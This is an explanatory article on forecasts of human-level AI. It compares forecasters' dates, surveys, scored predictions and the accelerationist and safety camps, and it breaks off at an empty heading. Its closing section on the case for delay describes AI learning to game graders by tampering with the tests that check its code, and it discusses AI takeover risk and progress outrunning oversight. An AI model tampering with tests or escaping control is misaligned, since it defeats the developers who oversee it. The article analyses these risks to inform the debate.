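# Hardware growth and the date of human-level AI: the dispute between accelerationists and safety advocates

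## What is being forecast, and who disagrees

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all non-physical work, such as programming, accounting, legal drafting and scientific analysis. As of early December 2026, forecasters' dates for its arrival range from 2027 to the second half of the century.

People also disagree about what developers should do. Some want them to build human-level AI as fast as they can. Others want them to slow down or stop until someone knows how to keep such systems under control, and a smaller group wants them to work on protective technology first. The date and the policy are separate questions, since some people who expect human-level AI within a few years want to race and others want a halt.

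Much of the dispute over dates is about hardware. For more than a decade, companies have used more and more computing power to build AI models, and the models have become more capable. How long this trend can continue, and how much each further increase improves the models, depends on what the computing power does.

### How computing power turns into capability

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these numbers. The developer's software takes a passage of text, has the model guess the next word, compares the guess with the real word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then refine the model in "post-training", for instance by having it attempt mathematics problems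 or programming tasks and strengthening whatever led to correct answers. The International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes a growing share of improvements to this second stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

All of this takes arithmetic, and the field calls the available amount of it compute. A common rule of thumb for the first stage is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of words (strictly, word fragments) of training text

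Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion words of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* takes this figure from the report it examines.

The rule also shows how hardware and data depend on each other. Training a larger model takes more compute, and so does training on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and the amount of training text should grow in roughly equal proportion, so a developer with four times the compute does best to double both. Extra chips improve a model much less without extra data.

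The main evidence that more compute produces better models is a set of regularities known as scaling laws. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the remaining error by about 11 percent. These small gains in predicting text have accompanied large gains in useful skill, but the formula can't be used to predict which skill will appear at which point. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range and add that simple versions of them sometimes break down.

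Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that developers have raised training compute by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better processors. Its *AI software progress* explains that better algorithms, cleaner data and improved training techniques let a model reach the same capability with less computation. For example, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, has since fallen about threefold a year.

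Forecasters combine hardware and software progress into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains its next model on four times the compute, with methods that need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains in chips, spending and algorithms to estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, with a lot of uncertainty in each factor.

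The two factors in that product are linked. Researchers find better algorithms largely by testing ideas, which usually means training a model. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* lists experiments alongside large-scale training as a reason why compute matters. A chip shortage would slow software progress too, even if AI were supplying the ideas.

### The milestones

"Human-level" is too vague a target for a forecast because it leaves open which humans and which work are meant, so many forecasters use more precise definitions. Three of the most common come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that it published in April 2025. These three are listed below from least to most demanding, followed by a fourth from surveys of AI researchers.

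AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) turns this into a thought experiment in which the company removes all its human programmers and gives the AI 5 percent of its compute. The AI meets the milestone if work goes as fast as it would with the programmers and no AI. Programmers working with AI could still outperform AI alone, so a company might keep its programmers after the milestone is reached.

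A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would rather use on its own than have the best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding, research requires picking a direction, deciding which experiments deserve scarce compute, and working out what the results mean, a skill that the AI Futures Project calls research taste. An Automated Coder makes experiments faster to carry out, and a Superhuman AI Researcher also chooses them as well as the top human would. Many forecasts focus on this milestone because AI development no longer needs human researchers once it is reached.

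Both of those concern work inside an AI company. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. To qualify, a system must be able to automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all of them at once, since there might not be enough chips. Of the four, TED-AI is the closest to human-level AI as defined above, but it is somewhat harder to reach because it requires matching top experts rather than skilled people in general. The group concedes that its step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough.

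Full automation of labour covers every occupation, including nursing, plumbing and other physical work, so it needs capable robots as well as capable software. People disagree about what the phrase requires. The survey wording that the AI Futures Project quotes is about "all human occupations becoming fully automatable", which concerns what machines could do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also require economic deployment. Even the survey's respondents seem to have found the phrase hard to interpret, because their median date for full automation fell 69 years after their median for machines that outperform people at every task, although an occupation is presumably made up of tasks.

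Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental work. It is a higher threshold than TED-AI, but it could come before or after full automation of labour, because a system could excel at mental work before anyone had built enough robots to do physical jobs such as plumbing.

Other definitions are in use, so two people who both predict "AGI by 2030" may be predicting quite different things. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", and an older survey used the ability to do most professions as well as a typical human, a much lower standard than matching top experts.

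They may also mean different stages of the same thing. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. Computer scientists usually forecast the capability, and economists the effects. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also counts the time until a "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

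### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast, or timeline, assigns probabilities to a range of years. Headlines reduce it to a single year, and there is more than one way to choose that year.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 20 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45 percent over later decades and "never". The most likely single year is 2028. The median, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2030, because the running total first passes 50 percent that year. The median usually comes later than the most likely year because a technology can arrive fifty years late but not fifty years early. For example, in a December 2025 forecast that he has since revised, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put his median for the Automated Coder at mid-2032. He gave it a 10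 percent chance of arriving by mid-2027, only five years earlier, and a 10 percent chance of arriving after 2085.

Several newspapers have confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. *AI 2027* set its decisive events in a year its authors thought especially likely, but its two main forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, had median dates for AGI of 2028 and 2031. When the group published a new model some months later, the newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median-type figure and reported a big retreat. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects to this comparison. The forecasters had moved their dates later, but by less than the headlines implied.

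The same group also separates its mathematical model's output from its "all-things-considered" forecast, in which each author adjusts that output for whatever the model may have left out or got wrong. Lifland's adjustment was about a year and a half in late 2025.

Most of the early dates now in circulation are conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, "without any slowdown interventions".

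A forecast that assumes nothing slows development can differ greatly from an unconditional one. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance of some milestone by 2028 if nothing slows development, a 10 percent chance if governments or companies do slow it, and a 40 percent chance that they will. The unconditional probability is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10, or 34 percent. The forecaster can therefore give even odds by 2028 if development isn't slowed and still think the milestone probably won't be reached by then.

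Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supporting documents implied that they did, while some of its authors assumed there would be no such slowdowns. It then settled on forecasting what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is stricter than assuming no deliberate slowdown, because it also excludes unintended delays, such as those caused by a recession or a war.

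A forecast's conditions matter most when the forecaster also recommends a policy. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and previously led AI safety at a US government institute, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year "if we do not slow". In the same interview he called for developers to slow down. If they do and no superintelligence appears, his forecast will be neither confirmed nor refuted, because its condition never held.

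### The camps

Accelerationists want developers to build advanced AI as fast as possible, or at least oppose deliberate efforts to slow it down. The name comes from "effective accelerationism", an online movement that formed in 2022, but the camp also includes people who have little interest in the movement's philosophy and simply want their own country to build advanced AI first.

Safety advocates will accept slower development to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. Some ask for pacing, a deliberate limit on the speed of the most advanced work without a full halt. Others go further. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to end in human extinction. They are much less certain about timing. They would not rule out AI more capable than any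 human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

People who expect human-level AI to take decades agree only on the timing. Some doubt that present methods will lead to it at all, and others think the economy will take a long time to absorb whatever the laboratories produce. They also favor a wide range of policies.

Defensive accelerationists want to speed up technologies that protect people, such as secure software and early disease detection, ahead of those that can do harm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed the idea in 2023 under the abbreviation d/acc.

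The grid below crosses the expected date with the preferred policy and places one person or group in each cell.

| Preferred policy | Expects it within about ten years | Expects it later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Mechanize |
| Delay | Paul Christiano | Gary Marcus |
| Defence | Vitalik Buterin | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |

Some fit their cells in the table better than others. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China, so he favours speed more to win that race than for its own sake. The start-up Mechanize has the stated aim of automating the whole economy, but two of its founders argued in 2025 that this was probably decades off. Buterin treats the arrival of AGI within a few years as a possibility to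 prepare for, without committing to a date. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient. Their forecast of decades refers mainly to the spread of AI through the economy, not to its first appearance in a laboratory.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, fits the two camps least well, because he doubted that human-level AI was near but still worried about the systems that companies were already building. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 that human-level AI would not exist by 2029, and the next year he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.

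## Estimates of the date, and how earlier forecasts have fared

Individual forecasters who published in November 2026 gave much earlier dates than the large surveys of experts. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and Mowshowitz puts the chance of that at a little under 50 percent. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has a later median date of 2040 for full automation, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

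The surveys cover many more people, but they are older. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives figures from LEAP, a standing panel of experts who answered in April and May 2026. The most quoted survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. AI Impacts, a research project that has polled researchers since 2016, reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

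| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What the forecast is about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, on the same condition | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
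| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
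| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | Median 2116 |

The estimates differ partly because people are forecasting different things, as Erdil's two entries show, and partly because they made their forecasts at different times. Patel writes that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away, and that he changed his mind over three months. The LEAP panel answered before those three months began.

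### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's members are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). The institute also puts some of the questions to the public.

The spring 2026 survey, the panel's eighth, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile employee (by 2025 standards) on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the institute's post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", with no limit on cost. The figures presumably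 use the fuller definition, which appears beside them in the post.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The institute then asked in which year this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

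Neither 2050 nor 2047 is an even-odds date, because both leave out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. For the experts, the overall chance by 2050 is

0.8 × 50 percent = 40 percent

To bring the overall chance up to 50 percent, the conditional chance has to reach

50 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 percent

That is halfway between the experts' 50 percent for 2050 and their 75 percent for 2065, so their even-odds date is about 2057. This is an approximation because it assumes a nearly straight line between two points and combines medians from two separate questions. The same arithmetic gives a 20 percent chance by 2039. The institute's own heading refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" but omits the condition, so quoting it makes the experts' even-odds date seem about seven years earlier than it is.

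The question is also about when most panellists will *agree* that AGI exists, rather than when it arrives. A vote of the panel can settle this even if nobody finds a decisive test, but the wording probably pushes the dates back. A company might have such a system in its laboratory for months before selling it, running costs might take longer to fall below the limit, and experts might then argue for years about whether it counts. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 and five years of argument should answer 2040. The vote also depends on who is on the panel by then, which nobody can know for a date in the 2050s. Nobody knows how many years all this adds, and panellists may have ignored the wording and answered with the date when they expect AGI to arrive.

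The panel's expectations of AI have risen slowly. In the summer of 2025 and again in this survey, the institute asked how important AI will be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

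One of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 had nearly come true before the survey closed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the record at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

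### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts polls people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and asked about two milestones. The first, "high-level machine intelligence," is AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, "full automation of labor," is reached when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

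The researchers' combined forecast, which assumed that science would continue undisrupted, gave machines a 10 percent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. It gave them a 10 percent chance of outperforming people in every occupation by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116.

The two dates are hard to reconcile, since occupations consist of tasks. AI Impacts put the two questions to different participants, so no individual needs to have contradicted themselves. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, so the wording probably accounts for most of the difference. People asked about "every task" are likely to think of what software can do, while people asked about "every occupation" are likely to think of nurses, judges and plumbers, and therefore of robots, regulations and customers who prefer a human, even though the definition excludes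 most of this. The two groups were only ten years apart on the earliest plausible date but 69 years apart on the median, so the wording mattered far more for the long run.

Anyone who cites "what AI researchers think" can therefore give either 2047 or 2116 as the date, using the same survey. Sarma and colleagues also attribute the gap to how the question was framed, but they describe the 2047 milestone by the older survey's weaker standard, that AI can do most professions as well as a typical human.

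The medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2090. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a smooth curve through each person's three points and merge thousands of curves into one, and that both steps involve judgement. A respondent whose last answer is "90 percent by 2090" has said little about 2150, so the estimate for that year depends largely on which curve the analyst chooses. This matters more for the occupations question, where much of the probability lies far in the future.

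The answers also change from one survey to the next. Between 2022, when 738 researchers responded, and 2023, the date for every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

AI Impacts polled researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median respondent thought AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in the same month the survey was published. The 2054 date was odd even before that, because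 it is seven years later than the date the 2023 respondents gave for machines outperforming people at every task, presumably including mathematics.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it later, produces a continuously updated estimate. Its best-known AGI question is about when a single system will be able to pass a long conversation test, answer exam questions, write code and assemble a model car from instructions. In 2020 its users put this about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 their median forecast was about 2031. That figure predates the developments that changed forecasts in 2026. It is also a poor guide to when AI will match people at office work, because assembling the car requires some robotic skill.

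### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's dates have attracted more press coverage than any other group's, partly because it keeps publishing them. The table lists the median dates that its two main forecasters gave for AGI, which they define as Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* appears) | 2028 | 2031 |
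| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The dates moved later through 2025 for several reasons. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland corrected errors in the group's model and accounted for evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

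In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that over the previous three to five months, AI had improved at programming faster than they had expected. They reversed direction and moved the AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030.

Two of Kokotajlo's changes show how much such a date depends on a few inputs. He had assumed that the time horizon at 80 percent success was doubling every 5.5 months, and that an Automated Coder would need a horizon of three working years. He now assumed a doubling every 4 months and a required horizon of one working year, which he had lowered because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. If the horizon starts at three hours and a working year has 2,000 hours, the old assumptions require about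 11 doublings, which take 60 months, and the new ones require a little over 9, which take 38 months. Revising one growth rate and one guess about what the job requires therefore brings the date forward by nearly two years in this calculation, which is simpler than the real model because it leaves out AI speeding up its own development.

The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's forecasts were overconfident. In the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowers the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent.

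The largest jump came in November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, everyone who wrote the new update thought 2027 likely. In August, even the fastest version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of AI speeding up research as much as they now believed it was.

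In January 2026 the group published corrections to articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc.*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*. Some articles had compared the scenario's most likely year with a later median and wrongly implied that the forecasters had once been confident of 2027. Several had also mistaken the date on the group's website, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's opinion. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

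The group's own November headline, which announced that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all", could mislead readers in the other direction, because it sounds like a return to an old position. Neither forecaster's median for AGI was as early as 2027 when the scenario appeared. The authors now give AI of that standard a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028, which for Lifland in particular is much earlier than anything he had forecast before.

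The forecasts have moved even more over longer periods. In 2018 Kokotajlo entered a forecast on Metaculus that implied a median of roughly 2070. By the end of 2020 his estimate was 2030, though this was for the "point of no return" rather than AGI itself. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021 and 2038 at the start of 2024.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can already be checked, unlike those for 2050. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed the ones made over the previous year and a half, including his own. Many come from LEAP, which he joined in August 2025, so his review also tests the accuracy of the forecasters behind the LEAP dates above.

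| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competition programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
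| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were too low, though higher than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks a reader would have done pretty well by expecting whatever these executives promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

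He gives two reasons for his misses. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. Early on, a score tends to grow by multiplication, so one that has gone from 2 to 4 percent is more likely to go from 10 to 20 later than from 10 to 12. A forecast that adds a couple of points a year will be far too low by the time the score reaches the middle of the scale.

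AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected it, and Gary Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

Most of the forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or jobs by now, though they were wrong about what it would be able to do. People who expect decades of gradual change have been making much the same prediction about the economy in the short run.

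Some forecasts were too high. In a separate survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected AI to score 88 percent by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the actual score was 81 percent. Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He also chose which forecasts to include in his review. Still, more forecasts were too low than too high, and they missed by much larger margins.

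### The *AI 2027* scenario against events

*AI 2027* can be tested differently because it describes a sequence of events month by month. Its authors have graded it by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. If the scenario had a measure rising ten points in a year and it rose six, it is moving at 60 percent of the scenario's pace.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated about 65 percent overall in February 2026. With more data, their estimate rose to about 75 percent by July, and their August update gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. The range is wide because the result depends on which measures the graders include and how they average them. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent, while the median of the individual predictions was 84 percent.

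The separate measures are more informative than the average. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion by the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion, and Anthropic's reached about $65 billion in September 2026, when the scenario predicted $38 billion for its leading company. Scores on SWE-bench Verified at first rose much more slowly than predicted, from 72 percent to 74.5 percent by mid-2025 instead of to 85 percent. The speed-up that AI gives programmers also lagged the forecast, mainly because the authors later decided that they had initially overestimated it.

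The group's forecast for time horizons is harder to grade, because they grew at 1.04 times the pace its 2025 model implied but 0.66 times the pace of a curve the group had published by mistake.

The political predictions for mid-2026 fared worst. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring chips a national priority, and the leading American company secures itself against criminal hackers and disloyal employees. The authors concede that neither seems to have happened. They say their biggest numerical error was expecting the public to pay much more attention to AI than it has.

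Kokotajlo checks his other methods by converting the pace of progress so far into a date. The scenario, published in April 2025, has coding fully automated around the start of 2027, some 20 months later. At 75 percent of that speed, automation would take about 27 months and arrive in mid-2027. At 60 percent, it would take 33 months and arrive in early 2028. This calculation assumes that the rest of the scenario will unfold at the same fraction of the predicted speed as its opening did, but the later stages depend on AI rapidly accelerating its own development. In February the authors also expected growth in chips and staff to slow down. When they allowed for this, their projection for the period between full coding automation and superintelligence shifted from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

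The authors graded their own predictions, which calls for some caution, although they published each prediction and result in a spreadsheet that others can check. A pace of 70 to 90 percent is impressive for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction, but the result covers only about the first third of the scenario's claims, which are also the least contentious.

### From short-range results to long-range dates

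People who disagree about AI in 2040 may still agree about next year, and a short-range forecast is evidence about the long range only where their predictions differ. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in the same year, would dispute little of this. If Erdil's predictions come true, that will not show which forecaster is right about the longer run.

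Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, applies this to the November revision. He points out that people who forecast late dates usually dispute the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because excelling at everything may require data from other fields that is slow to collect. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research doesn't bear on that step, so METR's findings give people who expected progress to stall there no reason to change their minds.

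The largest misses in Todd's list were on competition programming and mathematics problems. A computer or an expert can check the answers to these problems, which makes it much easier to train AI on them. A forecaster who was badly wrong about FrontierMath may have been wrong about AI in general, or only about the kind of work that suits current training methods. Forecasts about managing a project or teaching a class might prove similarly wrong, but the mathematics results can't establish that.

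The estimate of 2054 for a famous open problem is harder to dismiss, because it was a long-range forecast by a large group of specialists and within two years it seems to have proved 28 years too late. Any argument for a late date for human-level AI has lost much of its support if it relies on the difficulty of original mathematics or on the idea that AI can only recombine what people already know. The error does very little to weaken arguments based on robots, regulation or how slowly companies reorganise, and people who make those arguments expected the small economic effects seen so far.

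Forecasters have no agreed rule for how much a wrong short-range forecast should change a long-range one. In 2022 Lifland found that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his median estimate for AGI from 2060 to about 2050. The superforecasters on LEAP underestimated a series of results in 2025 and 2026. By May 2026 they had raised their expectation of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.4 points, and their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was still more than two decades away.

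## The case that human-level AI is close and should be delayed

Christiano and the AI Futures Project give some of the earliest dates for AI that surpasses human experts, and both want developers to slow down before they build it. Their proposals differ, but they and others who want a delay share most of the following argument:

1. AI will soon do most of the work of AI research.
2. AI will then improve faster than people can test it, understand it or make laws for it.
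3. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make AI that is far more capable than people do what its developers intend.
4. Spies and criminals can steal an AI company's models and research secrets, so a company can't contain a dangerous model just by keeping it off the market.
5. Developers therefore need to buy time now, before AI takes over AI research.

### How the argument works

The argument starts from recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. This loop is already partly under way at AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could barely produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. The AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply in November because of METR's estimate of the speed-up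 inside Anthropic.

Oversight doesn't speed up in the same way. Suppose a company brings out a new generation of models every six months, and outside testers need two months to examine one, which leaves four months to spare. If automated research cuts the gap between generations to six weeks, the testers will still be studying one model when the company starts using the next. Governments, which Amodei compares to the slow-speaking tree Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*, are slower still.

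Alignment is the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. Much post-training relies on a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the AI's work. An AI can therefore learn to earn high scores without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. Developers catch many such cases because they can read the code, but they would find this much harder with work that no human fully understands.

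The risk of theft rules out one alternative to slowing down now, which is to race until there are clear signs of danger and then stop. That plan depends on companies keeping their models secure. A finished model is a file of parameters, or weights, and anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model. If a rival government already has a copy when the danger appears, a company that stops will leave the rival ahead.

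Only parts of the argument depend on when human-level AI arrives. If AI won't automate AI research for thirty years, there is little reason to slow down today. Whether progress would outrun oversight once AI does automate research depends on how fast that progress is, and the answer could be the same in 2050 as in 2027. The weaknesses in alignment and security already exist, but the date determines how long people have to fix them. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 can agree that today's methods are inadequate and still expect researchers to improve them in time.

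### Christiano's forecast and proposed halt

Christiano made his case in three lectures and an interview with Patel in November 2026. He gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. He uses the term to mean AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Such AI could overthrow a government.

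He puts the risk that AI takes over in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and well above 10 percent if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. These figures are roughly consistent:

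⅓ chance of superintelligence × ½ chance of disaster ≈ 17 percent

This assumes that the disaster would follow superintelligence within the same year.

His main short-term worry is that companies are automating their own research, which could rapidly increase both the amount and quality of the labour that goes into AI. He also thinks a system could become too capable for people to control even if it were trained entirely inside a data centre. Forecasters who give later dates dispute this step.

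Christiano wants the leading companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their weights and research secrets. He argues that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving itself, and the American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He also doubts that companies' risk assessments would reveal the problem in time.

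The pause would apply to better methods, which are much easier to steal than a building full of chips. It is less clear what would end the pause. Patel mentions only security, while Mowshowitz describes a pause that lasts until both security and alignment are ready. The difference matters because a company can draw up a list of security measures and work through it, but nobody knows how long alignment will take, and there is no agreed test for when it is finished.

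Christiano expects better graders to help with alignment for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes AI will work out the rest during the intelligence explosion. Relying on AI to solve the problem of whether people can rely on it is probably the weakest part of his plan. A slower pace would help by lengthening the period in which AI can do useful safety research but can't yet overpower anyone.

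Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave the interview as a private citizen.

### AI 2040: Plan A

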